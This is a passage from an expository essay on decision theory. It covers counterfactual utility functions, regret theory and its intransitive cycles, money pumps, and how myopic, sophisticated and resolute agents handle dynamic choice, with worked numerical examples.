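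That conclusion relies on an unusually demanding definition, which applies to coarse descriptions of outcomes as well as complete ones. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that limiting it to complete descriptions would only narrow the scope of their results. Mongin and Baccelli raise a more technical objection to the later version of the approach in Bradley's 2017 book. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit more than one pair of probability and desirability functions. The expected utility formula may hold for one pair but not for another, so it is unclear whether the agent maximises expected utility.

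### A dispute in medical statistics

Statisticians have recently had a similar debate about the maxim "first, do no harm". Some express the maxim as a utility function in which killing a patient who would otherwise have lived counts for more than saving a patient who would otherwise have died. The value of a treatment then depends partly on what a different treatment would have done.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, object with an example. A player has to fire a six-chamber revolver containing one bullet, but may switch to a seven-chamber revolver that also contains one. If the two guns are independent, there is a 1/6 · 6/7 = 6/42 chance that the switch saves the player's life and a 5/6 · 1/7 = 5/42 chance that it costs it. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost, the value of switching is

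½ · 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

The function therefore recommends keeping the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that such functions violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that a money pump against them "should be possible", though they do not construct one.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) find a different problem, using three imaginary options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible results from worst to best: death, two grades of drug-resistant disease, latent disease, and a cure with or without side effects.

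| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the worse drug-resistant form, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the milder drug-resistant form, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps at least as many patients as it harms, and so does switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones. A doctor who makes both switches on that basis ends up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment.

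In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend these utility functions against both objections. They first apply the numbers from the revolver example to a judge who must either release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Bail leads to fewer new arrests overall, but 5/42 of the people concerned are arrested again because of it. A judge who especially wants to avoid harm caused by the state might reasonably prefer release, even though the same reasoning is absurd in the revolver case.

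Mikhaeil (2026), Gelman's co-author, partly accepts this in *The Application Matters*. He grants that the roulette example may show only that people do not have such preferences about revolvers, but he still doubts that these functions capture the medical maxim, which he reads as the individual doctor's commitment to the individual patient.

Gelman and Mikhaeil had also proposed a repair, which is to calculate each gun's chance of survival first and apply the asymmetry afterwards. This gives ½(6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84 in favour of switching. Koch and colleagues reply that this procedure is ambiguous, because several formulas can represent the same utility function for life and death. The formulas agree when the results are certain but disagree when applied to probabilities, and one of them gives −1/21 again.

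### The axioms on a larger space

Their answer to the charge of incoherence is to change what the preferences are about. Suppose there are two options, 0 and 1, which would lead to results y₀ and y₁. An ordinary utility function looks only at the result of the chosen option, and perhaps at the choice itself. Koch and colleagues use a function ũ(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the option chosen. The expected value of choosing d is

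V(d) = Σ P(y₀, y₁) · ũ(d; y₀, y₁)

with the sum running over all pairs of results. The general version allows any finite number of options and can include facts about the person concerned.

In this framework, an outcome is a choice together with everything that each available option would have led to. The main theorem is that preferences between probability distributions over such outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when some function ũ represents them in this way. The function ũ is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The proof is immediate because this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to longer descriptions of outcomes.

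Koch and colleagues say that an agent who cares about what might have been maximises expected utility, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson say that it does not. They agree that the agent may be rational, but disagree about whether a counterfactual can be part of the outcome to which the expected utility formula applies.

The theorem also resolves the two objections. The roulette player violates the axioms only if the outcomes are limited to life and death. In the tuberculosis example, taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is a different item from taking them instead of weak ones. The three comparisons therefore form a cycle among the treatments but not on the larger space.

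Adding one more axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, recovers ordinary utility. It requires the agent to be indifferent between any two situations in which they make the same choice for certain and have the same chances of each result from it, whatever the rejected options would have brought. In cases without uncertainty, this means that ũ(d; y₀, y₁) depends only on the choice and its actual result. The axiom is close to ethical actualism, stated as an axiom about preferences. An agent can reject it and still obey the original four axioms on the larger space.

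The larger space also requires the agent to compare choices made in different situations, such as taking a safe prize when the alternative was a good gamble and taking a risky prize when the alternative was a poor one. Nobody faces that choice directly. We can learn much less about ũ from choices within a single situation, because adding any fixed amount to ũ for both options, for a given pair of results, leaves all those choices unchanged.

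### A worked example

Koch and colleagues apply their framework to a variant of Allais's problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. If u($0) is 0, the first preference requires u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000) and the second requires the reverse.

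The regret function comes from the decision theorist David Bell. If the agent receives y and the other option would have paid z, the value is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

where λ sets how steeply regret grows. Doing better than the alternative adds at most 1. When λ is 0.003, missing an extra $1,000 subtracts about 19, missing $3,000 subtracts about 8,102, and missing $4,000 subtracts about 162,754.

In the first pair, the $4,000 gamble would win 80% of the time:

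- Taking the sure $3,000: 0.8 · 2,981 + 0.2 · 3,001 ≈ 2,985.
- Taking the gamble: 0.8 · 4,001 + 0.2 · (−8,102) ≈ 1,580.

The agent takes the sure money. For the second pair, Koch and colleagues assume that the two lotteries have separate, independent draws.

| Result of the two draws | Chance | Value if the agent chose 25% of $3,000 | Value if the agent chose 20% of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 5% | 2,981 | 4,001 |
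| Only the $3,000 lottery wins | 20% | 3,001 | −8,102 |
| Only the $4,000 lottery wins | 15% | −162,754 | 4,001 |
| Neither wins | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | −23,664 | −820 |

Now the agent prefers the chance of $4,000, so a single function produces both of the choices people commonly make. Independence fails over sums of money, but the axiom does not apply on the larger space. Each option in the second pair is still a mixture containing the corresponding option from the first, but the remaining parts of the two mixtures now differ, because each includes a record of which option the agent chose.

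This explanation is less intuitive than the story about refusing a guarantee. A 15% risk of missing $4,000 decides the second choice, because this function treats missing $4,000 as about twenty times as bad as missing $3,000. Both options even come out negative, although neither can lose the agent any money. The result also depends on how steep the function is, since at λ = 0.002 the agent would choose the chance of $4,000 in both pairs.

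The reversal depends on the separate draws. Suppose instead that a single ticket from 1 to 100 decides both lotteries in the second pair, with tickets 1–25 winning the $3,000 and tickets 1–20 the $4,000. The expected values are then about 746 for the chance of $3,000 and 395 for the chance of $4,000. Both are a quarter of the values in the first pair, so the reversal disappears.

The same is true of Allais's original prizes when Savage's tickets determine them. Ticket 1 pays nothing instead of a million under both 1B and 2B, and tickets 12–100 bring no regret under any option, so Bell's function cannot rank 1A above 1B and also 2B above 2A. Bradley and Stefánsson's version of regret allows both rankings, because it depends on whether the rejected option guaranteed a prize.

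Koch and colleagues therefore show that a preference shaped by regret need not violate any of the four axioms. They do not model sequential trades, and they mention money pumps only when reporting Gelman and Mikhaeil's objection. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent can pay $100 at the start to keep its gamble, or keep it for free by refusing every offer. If refusals are part of the outcome, these two ways of keeping the gamble may differ by more than the $100. Whether the agent still pays depends on how much it minds each refusal, which the four axioms do not specify.

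## Regret theory as a rival account of rational choice

Koch and colleagues keep the axioms by describing outcomes in more detail. Regret theory leaves outcomes as sums of money and changes the rule for comparing options. Several researchers developed it independently and published it in 1982. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility theory may only appear to fail, because people who will give up some money to avoid regret care about more than money. Bell was trying to defend the standard theory, whereas Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden were trying to expose problems with it.

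Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls that Loomes once asked him why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality, and that he replied he didn't think there was any real justification. Savage himself had proposed a rule in 1951, minimising the largest regret one might suffer, that could lead to cycles. Loomes later sketched a theory of regret to explain some of Kahneman and Tversky's experimental results, and the two developed it in Loomes and Sugden (1982), *Regret theory*.

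### Comparing options state by state

Suppose options A and B pay a_i and b_i in state i, which has probability p_i. Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, sets out the usual derivation. An agent who chose A and finds itself in state i gets the utility of a_i, adjusted for what B would have paid:

u(a_i) + R(u(a_i) − u(b_i))

The function R is increasing, with R(0) = 0. It adds something for rejoicing when A turns out better than B and takes something away for regret when it turns out worse. If the agent had chosen B, the value in the same state would have been u(b_i) + R(u(b_i) − u(a_i)). Subtracting the second from the first gives a function of the difference in utility alone:

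Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x)

The agent chooses A over B when

Σ p_i · Q(u(a_i) − u(b_i)) > 0.

The definition implies that Q(−x) = −Q(x), a property called skew symmetry, so whatever favours A over B counts equally against choosing B over A. If Q is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility. An agent can therefore feel strong regret and still choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, provided its regret and rejoicing grow in proportion to the difference.

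The theory makes new predictions when Q is nonlinear. Its advocates usually assume that Q is convex for positive differences, so doubling a difference more than doubles its weight. Liu calls this regret aversion. Bell's function from the worked example above has this shape, because R(x) = 1 − e^(−λx) gives Q(x) = x + e^(λx) − e^(−λx).

### One ticket or two

Regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, even though Samuelson's remark about the coin seems aimed at just this kind of feeling. If both options pay the same in some state, the difference there is zero and Q(0) is zero, so replacing the shared payment with another doesn't change the preference between the two options. This is why neither Bell's function nor any other Q can produce Allais's pattern with Savage's tickets.

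To see this in numbers, take the utilities used earlier, with u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 10 and u($5M) = 12, and let Q(x) = x³. In Savage's layout, tickets 12–100 drop out of both choices. Ticket 1 and tickets 2–11 then give the same sum for 1B against 1A as for 2B against 2A:

0.01 · (−10)³ + 0.10 · 2³ = −10 + 0.8 = −9.2

The agent takes 1A and 2A, which were Savage's corrected answers. (An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would take 1B and 2B.)

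If the lottery operator instead draws a separate ticket for each option, the first choice stays the same, because 1A pays a million on any ticket. In the second choice, new combinations of outcomes become possible.

| Result of the two draws | Chance | Q for 2B against 2A |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2B wins | 8.9% | 12³ = 1,728 |
| Both win | 1.1% | 2³ = 8 |
| Only 2A wins | 9.9% | (−10)³ = −1,000 |
| Neither wins | 80.1% | 0 |

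The weighted sum is about +54.9, so the agent prefers 2B, which gives Allais's pattern. The pattern does not require separate draws, because it depends on how often the two prizes coincide. If a single ticket settles both options but 2B's prize is on tickets 91–100, as in Hagen's rearrangement, the sum is 0.10 · 1,728 − 0.11 · 1,000 = 62.8, and the agent again chooses 2B.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) show in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that, when the draws are separate, the pattern requires Q to give more weight to the gap between nothing and five million than to the gap between nothing and one million plus the gap between one million and five million. They call this property super-additivity. In the example, 1,728 is more than 1,000 + 8. Every strictly convex Q is super-additive for positive differences, but super-additivity is not enough to produce the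 pattern, because the agent must also prefer 1A to 1B.

Their version also predicts when the pattern should disappear. With a logarithmic utility function and one exponential form of Q, an agent who starts with more than about $21,000 chooses 1B and 2B, a pair of choices that expected utility allows.

The same sum applies if the player never learns what the rejected lottery would have paid and averages over the possibilities, though it is less clear that anyone feels regret this way. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, imagine a gambler who plays roulette instead of craps and loses. They find it unnatural for the gambler to compare this loss with each possible roll of dice that nobody watched. More likely, the gambler just regrets not playing craps.

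### Three lotteries with the same odds

Regret theory keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up transitivity. Take three equally likely states and three options, with payments already expressed as utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With Q(x) = x³, the comparisons are:

- A against B: ((−1)³ + (−1)³ + 2³)/3 = 2.
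- B against C: ((−1)³ + 2³ + (−1)³)/3 = 2.
- C against A: (2³ + (−1)³ + (−1)³)/3 = 2.

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, although each option offers an equal chance of 1, 2 and 3. A does worse than B by one unit in two of the three states, but better by two units in state 3, and a convex Q gives the two-unit gap more weight than the two one-unit gaps combined. The cycle disappears if each option has a separate draw, because every pair of outcomes is then as likely as its reverse, which leaves the agent indifferent.

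The result is harder to accept if we add 0.1 to every payment of B and call the new option B+. B+ gives at least as good a chance as A of reaching any level of gain, and a better chance of reaching some levels, such as 3.1. But the agent still prefers A, by ((−1.1)³ + (−1.1)³ + 1.9³)/3 ≈ 1.4. Allais thought that rationality required very little, but he did think it ruled out this kind of preference.

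Loomes and Sugden regarded the cycles as a point in the theory's favour. In 1983 they used the cycles to explain preference reversals, in which people choose a 97% chance of $4 over a 31% chance of $16 but put a higher price on the second bet. If a person is indifferent between each bet and its price, and prefers more money to less, these preferences form a cycle.

Could a milder Q avoid the trouble? Replace the payments 1, 2 and 3 with any three utilities x < y < z, arranged in the same way. All three comparisons come to the same number:

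(Q(z − x) − Q(y − x) − Q(z − y))/3

Preferences cycle in one direction if Q(y − x) + Q(z − y) − Q(z − x) is positive, and in the other if it is negative. Transitivity therefore requires Q(z − x) = Q(y − x) + Q(z − y) for every such triple x, y, z. A continuous Q satisfies this only if it is linear, which makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser.

This is awkward for regret theory's explanation of Allais's choices. When the lotteries are drawn separately, regret explains the pattern only if the gap from nothing to five million counts for more than the gaps from nothing to one million and from one million to five million combined. But an agent who weighs the gaps this way must also have cyclic preferences among three lotteries that pay nothing, one million and five million in rotated order across the outcomes of a single draw.

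### Regret without cycles

One might blame the additive formula, and look for some other way of combining regret across states. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, closed off that escape. In their general version, ψ(a, b) measures the regret or rejoicing from receiving a when the other option would have paid b. The agent finds A at least as good as B when

V(ψ(a₁, b₁), p₁; … ; ψ(aₙ, bₙ), pₙ) ≥ 0

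where V can combine the feelings and their probabilities in any continuous way that counts more rejoicing, or less regret, in an option's favour. Even so, if the preferences are transitive, they are expected-utility preferences.

The first step of the proof is that a transitive agent of this kind must be indifferent between any two options with the same odds, such as A and B above. Chang and Liu (2024) pointed out in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* that this step, as first printed, fails without completeness, the assumption that the agent can compare any two options. Their simplest counterexample is an agent who never finds any option at least as good as any other, so its preferences are trivially transitive. Bikhchandani and Segal corrected the step in their *Errata* by adding completeness and the condition that an option paying more in every state is better.

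They also spelled out the continuity assumption. The form they had used depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, so together with completeness it already implies indifference between options with the same probabilities. The proof would therefore assume what it set out to show. *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2024) proves the step again from a weaker continuity condition that depends on states as well, so the theorem still holds.

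Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, reaches a similar conclusion from the axioms. Regret theory belongs to a wider class of theories in which choices depend on how the outcomes of two lotteries are correlated, as well as on each lottery's probabilities. Of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, only transitivity must be dropped to allow such choices.

Anyone who wants regret to affect choices without creating cycles has to give up comparing options state by state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014) instead let the agent compare a result with the whole rejected lottery. If these preferences are transitive, the agent in effect compares the result with the rejected lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum they find exactly as good as that lottery. For example, an agent who wins $50 feels regret if the rejected lottery was worth $60 to them.

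Several known alternatives to expected utility fit this description. In one family, a mixture of two lotteries ranks between the two. Another family includes rank-dependent utility, which, like Buchak's theory, can give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. But the change alone does not guarantee transitivity, since Bikhchandani and Segal also give an intransitive rule of this kind.

There is a transitive case closer to the original formula. For separately drawn lotteries, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan take Q(x) proportional to a^x − a^(−x), with a greater than 1. The sum over all combinations of results then separates into parts, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher value of

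E[a^(u)] / E[a^(−u)]

where E is the average over the lottery's results. Each lottery gets a single score, and scores can't run in a circle. This agent can make Allais's choices without having cyclic preferences among separately drawn lotteries. It does so by violating independence, though, which brings back the arguments about exploitation that Allais's choosers faced in the first place.

A more modest proposal accepts cycles but limits where they occur. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) describes a regret model that treats similar options separately from dissimilar ones. People could then choose in cycles among the small, similar gambles used in laboratories, but not when they invest or buy insurance. That would limit the practical harm, but it doesn't address the objection that a cycle is irrational wherever it occurs.

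### A different preference for each menu

Loomes and Sugden answer that charge by arguing that the options in the cycle only look the same from one choice to the next, because choosing A and rejecting B is a different experience from choosing A and rejecting C. A preference formed when A and B are the only options need not carry over to a choice between A and C. In *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, Sugden (1985) examined whether regret is rational, and the economist Paul Anand has also defended intransitive preferences.

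Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, puts the burden of proof on the critic. Economists often say they take their idea of rationality from David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their ends. On that view, cyclic preferences are irrational only if they come from inconsistent beliefs. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in the example may know exactly what each option pays in every state and have these preferences because it expects to mind large gaps more.

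The example confirms this. The value of choosing one option and rejecting another is here the average of u + R over the three states. By the symmetry of the table, "A, rejecting B", "B, rejecting C" and "C, rejecting A" all have the same value, and the three opposite experiences all have a value two units lower. This is an ordinary ranking of the six experiences, with ties. The cycle appears only when one leaves the rejected option out of each description.

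This agent has chosen A over B. An exploiter now offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time for a fee worth 0.1 units of utility. If the agent considers only the current offer, it accepts all three. It ends up with A again, having rejected B again, but 0.3 units worse off in every state.

According to the menu defence, each payment made sense. Once the exploiter has offered C, keeping A means having A and rejecting C, rather than having A and rejecting B. Having A and rejecting C is one of the three bad experiences, so the offer leaves the agent worse off, and the fee buys an experience as good as the one it lost. That is a fair description of the agent's feelings, but after thirty offers the agent would have paid repeatedly for an experience no better than the one it started with, so it ought to be willing to pay the exploiter to stay away.

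Loomes and Sugden replied in 1987 with *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, which gives a version of the theory for three or more options. Under this version, an agent doesn't get caught in an endless cycle and can't be money-pumped into bankruptcy. This is weaker than a guarantee that the agent will never pay for something it could have kept for free.

Foresight helps against the simplest exploiter, who makes each offer only after the agent has accepted the one before. An agent that looks ahead stops after the first swap, as the professor with the three contracts did, so it keeps C and pays only one fee.

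A more persistent exploiter does better, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose there will be exactly three offers, whether or not the agent accepts the earlier ones. Each time, the exploiter offers the option that beats whatever the agent then holds, for the same fee. An agent that reasons backwards from its pairwise preferences will think as follows:

- At the third offer, it will accept, because the new option beats the one it holds.
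- At the second offer, accepting leads to two swaps from there, and refusing leads to one. The option it would reach after two swaps beats the option it would reach after one, so it will accept.
- At the first offer, accepting leads back to A with three fees paid. Refusing leads to B with two fees paid. A beats B by more than a fee, so it accepts.

The agent pays 0.3 units and ends up with the option it could have kept by refusing every offer, even though it foresaw the whole series.

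If the exploiter instead offers all three options at once, pairwise preferences can't settle the agent's choice, because for each option there is another the agent prefers. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, handles such cases by letting the preference between two options depend on which other options are available. His axioms for two options resemble Savage's without transitivity.

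A simple rule of this kind adds up each option's scores against all the others. A scores +2 against B and −2 against C, for a total of zero, and B and C also total zero. The agent is indifferent among the three, so it keeps A and pays nothing.

This rule also corrects the odd preference for A over B+. In a straight choice between them, the agent takes A. But when C is also on the menu, the totals for A, B+ and C are about −0.6, 1.2 and −0.6, so it takes B+. Adding C has changed its choice between the other two. Many theorists would count that as a fault, but defenders of menu-dependent preferences would say it is to be expected, because C gives the agent something new to regret.

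The agent facing the persistent exploiter might therefore say that its menu was A, B and C from the beginning, since it knew about all the offers. On that menu it has no reason to pay for a swap, so it should plan to refuse all three offers. But if it refuses the first two, then at the third it holds A and can have C for a fee, while B is no longer available. If the agent now treats this as a choice between A and C, it prefers C and pays. To carry out its plan, it must keep judging A and C as members of the original menu. This means giving weight to B, which it can no longer have, and so violates decision-tree separability.

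## The view that forgone possibilities may guide later choices

Gustafsson's pump and Hammond's theorem both depend on decision-tree separability, which requires an agent to choose as if the parts of the tree it can no longer reach had never existed. In the late 1980s the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen each rejected this requirement. They thought an agent could violate independence without being exploited if its earlier risks and plans could affect its later choices.

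### Three agents in one tree

Suppose a game starts with a draw that has a 75% chance of ending it with no prize. If the game continues, the agent chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, planning to take the sure $3,000 gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to take the gamble gives a 20% chance of $4,000. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, a pattern called the common-ratio effect.

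A simple rule produces both preferences. Suppose the agent values a prospect at the average of its results, except that results below the prospect's own value count double. A chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, is then worth

px / (p + 2(1 − p)) = px / (2 − p)

which gives these values:

- $3,000 for sure: $3,000.
- An 80% chance of $4,000: about $2,667.
- A 25% chance of $3,000: about $429.
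- A 20% chance of $4,000: about $444.

Before the draw, the agent wants to gamble. If the game continues and the agent considers only the two options it then has, it wants the $3,000.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes three ways to handle such a conflict. A myopic agent takes each choice as it comes, so it plans to gamble and then switches to the $3,000. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts that it would switch, so it rules out the gamble and settles for the 25% chance of $3,000. But if someone offers to commit it to the gamble in advance for $10, it accepts, because $434 is better than $429. A resolute agent plans to gamble and does so, though without the plan it would have taken the $3,000.

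| Result | Chance | Myopic | Sophisticated, pays to fix the gamble | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draw ends the game | 75% | $0 | −$10 | $0 |
| The game continues and the gamble would win | 20% | $3,000 | $3,990 | $4,000 |
| The game continues and the gamble would lose | 5% | $3,000 | −$10 | $0 |
| Value before the draw | | $429 | $434 | $444 |

*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) restates a theorem that grew out of Hammond's work. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who accept separability and the principle of compound lotteries. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. Etchart-Vincent tests for consistency by comparing what the agent chooses in the tree with what it chooses when it must commit before the draw.

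The myopic and sophisticated agents both fail this test. Lotito counts the sophisticated agent as consistent because it carries out the plan it adopts, but it would prefer to carry out a different plan. The resolute agent passes by giving up separability. An agent could also give up the principle of compound lotteries, and then it need not treat a 25% chance of getting to choose $3,000 as equivalent to a 25% chance of $3,000.

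### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that critics create the inconsistency themselves. To predict that the agent will switch, they cut the later choice out of the tree and treat it as a new problem, ignoring the 75% chance of nothing. Ignoring that chance makes no difference for someone who satisfies independence, because it never affected how that person ranked the two options. But it did affect the ranking of the agent in the example, so critics who ignore it are assuming the separability that this agent rejects.

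Machina compared a risk that has passed to something the agent has consumed. Someone who had fish for lunch may not want it again for dinner, even though lunch is over. Similarly, if an agent has come through a 75% risk of getting nothing, having borne that risk may affect what it wants next.

On this view, the agent still considers the whole plan when it reaches the later choice. It values the plan to gamble at $444 and the plan to take the sure money at $429, so it gambles, as it intended. It would give up the gamble only for a sure sum of more than $3,111, whereas without the earlier draw $2,667 would have been enough. If the draw still had a 75% chance of ending the game, but the agent then received $3,000 instead of nothing, planning to take the sure money would guarantee $3,000, while planning to gamble would be worth about $2,905. On reaching the later choice, the agent would therefore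 take the $3,000, although its remaining options would be the same as before.

Machina's agent never changes its ranking of the two plans, so it needs no willpower. But it must know what the closed branches would have paid and how likely they were. Its later preferences may also look different from its original ones. In the example, someone who met the agent only after the draw would think it counted shortfalls about 1.14 times instead of twice. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, applied Machina's proposal to a standard model of choice with unknown odds and found that the updated preferences may violate that model's axioms.

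In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give the latest defence of ignoring forgone possibilities. They imagine someone comparing two tickets in a lottery that draws one number from 1 to 500. They argue that once this person learns the number was either 5 or 18, only what the tickets pay on those two numbers should matter. They call this principle Learning Elimination and distinguish it from the sure-thing principle, which concerns preferences the agent has before learning anything. Buchak's theory and several others violate the sure-thing principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

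This weakens Machina's charge that his critics beg the question, since a person can reject independence and still find Learning Elimination plausible. But anyone who rejects independence and accepts Learning Elimination can be made to pay to avoid information. Elga and Gustafsson show that if an agent prefers X to Y now, but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X whatever the answer to some question, it will pay a small sum to avoid learning the answer before it chooses. The sophisticated agent is in this position because it prefers the gamble before the draw, but will prefer the $3,000 if the game continues and won't care if the game has ended. Machina's agent rejects Learning Elimination and pays nothing.

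### The mother and the treat

Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin lands heads, so Abigail should get the treat. Benjamin could object that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses, and few people would call her irrational. Yet if she ignored the chance Benjamin had of winning the first toss, she would face the same choice as at the start, and her preference would require another toss.

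The example has the same structure as the kidney lottery, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the same reply, that fairness is part of the outcome. Gustafsson applies this reply to the choice after the toss. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it through favouritism, so the mother can ignore the closed branch and still have a reason not to toss again.

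Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* why a second toss would be unfair. The children have equal chances if the mother keeps to the first result. If she tosses again whenever Abigail wins, Benjamin has a 1/2 chance of winning the first toss and a 1/4 chance of losing it and winning the second. That gives him a 3/4 chance overall and leaves Abigail with 1/4.

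Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case. A decision maker can give all of some good to one person, or toss a coin between two others and give the winner slightly less of it. Once the coin has landed, it may seem wasteful not to give the whole good to the first person. They reply that the toss benefited both of the others by giving them a chance, and that ignoring the result would destroy that benefit. A decision maker who values chances like this can predict that they will honour the toss, so they are both sophisticated and resolute. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this wise choice. Whether honouring the toss violates separability depends on whether the outcome includes the chances people had.

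Bradley and Stefánsson don't think the same defence works for Allais's choices. If people make those choices to avoid risk or regret, getting through the draw gives them no reason to gamble, because they can still avoid both by taking the sure prize. In the $3,000 example, an agent with this motive should plan from the start to take the $3,000 if it will choose after the draw, but should take the 20% chance of $4,000 if it must choose beforehand. These choices violate the principle of compound lotteries but not separability. Bradley and Stefánsson add that such an agent should prefer to choose after the draw, so it has no reason to pay $10 to commit to the gamble in advance.

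Their argument is a serious problem for Machina if people prefer the sure prize because it is certain, since the $3,000 is certain after the draw. It has less force against Allais's more abstract idea that the chances in a prospect complement one another. Someone who values chances in that way may care about the whole original prospect, including outcomes that are no longer possible.

### McClennen's resolute agent

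McClennen's defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) depends more on how well the agent does than on what risk feels like. Lotito explains that McClennen's resolute agent lets its initial evaluation settle its later choices, even when it must then choose an option it would otherwise like less.

The table above illustrates the practical argument for doing so. The sophisticated agent that pays to fix the gamble is always $10 poorer than the resolute agent, which gets the same gamble for free. Both agents prefer more money to less, before and after the draw. By its own standard, then, the sophisticated agent has wasted $10 because it could not rely on itself to carry out its plan.

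The argument is less clear when nobody offers to fix the gamble. The sophisticated agent then takes the $3,000 if the game continues, and does better than the resolute agent whenever the gamble would have lost. Before the draw the agent prefers to be resolute, but afterwards it prefers to switch if it considers only what is left. Saving $10 is also no reason to go through with the gamble after the draw, because the agent has already saved the money whatever it does next.

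Being resolute can also be difficult. In a 1976 example of Hammond's, retold by Lotito, someone is considering whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms them. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person becomes an addict, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person starts and then stops.

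Few people would recommend the resolute plan. Etchart-Vincent notes that people who doubt their willpower often look for outside help, which might support either of the other two plans. But someone who needs help to stop is no longer relying on resolve, and the help is a new option that should appear in the tree. The agent in the $3,000 example has no craving to overcome, so it may find it easier to keep to a plan.

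### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking attractive once someone explains how it works. He distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. In one, the description of each outcome includes whether the agent kept to its plan, which changes what the agent is choosing between. The other five do not change the outcomes.

In the counter-preferential version, the agent follows its plan even though, all things considered, it now prefers not to. Gustafsson calls this irrational. The agent adopted the plan because it was better than the alternatives at the time, but the alternative now is to abandon the plan, which the agent prefers.

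The best recent answer is that some requirements of rationality apply to a series of choices, not just to each choice. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou defends this idea in *Choosing Well* (2023), partly with the puzzle of the self-torturer. A person wears a device that causes pain and has many settings. Each step up brings more money and an increase in pain too small to matter, so the person always prefers the next setting. But the last setting is agony, and they would rather be back at the first. Andreou concludes that they must stop somewhere, even though this means turning down a setting they prefer, because they should not end up with a terrible result when a good one was available.

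Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, argues that Andreou's conclusion needs only a rule against choosing "covered" options, not categories such as "good" and "terrible". Option A is covered by option B if the agent prefers B to A and also prefers B to every option she likes less than A. For the professor with cyclic preferences, the original full professorship covers the same job minus a fee, so a series of swaps must not end with the job minus the fee. To obey the rule, the professor has to refuse a swap that looks attractive by itself. Thoma finds this no stranger than a single choice among all three contracts, where the professor must also pick one contract while preferring another.

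Gustafsson discusses the same rule but applies it only to the options still open. Applied this way, the rule gives no protection, because by the last offer the professor can no longer keep the full professorship for free, and nothing else covers the version with a fee. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether rationality can govern a series of choices as a whole. Thoma also suggests that preferences between options can misrepresent what a person cares about, in which case acting against a preference need not mean acting against one's aims. But she thinks this also counts against Andreou's categories.

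In the revision version, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so it later wants to do what it planned. As before, Gustafsson argues that needing this change suggests the original preferences were at fault. He adds that changing them is an extra option, missing from the original tree, and could carry a large enough penalty that it wouldn't be worth taking. Machina's agent avoids both objections because its preferences don't change. All along, it preferred to gamble if it had first faced a 75% risk of getting nothing, and to take the $3,000 if it hadn't.

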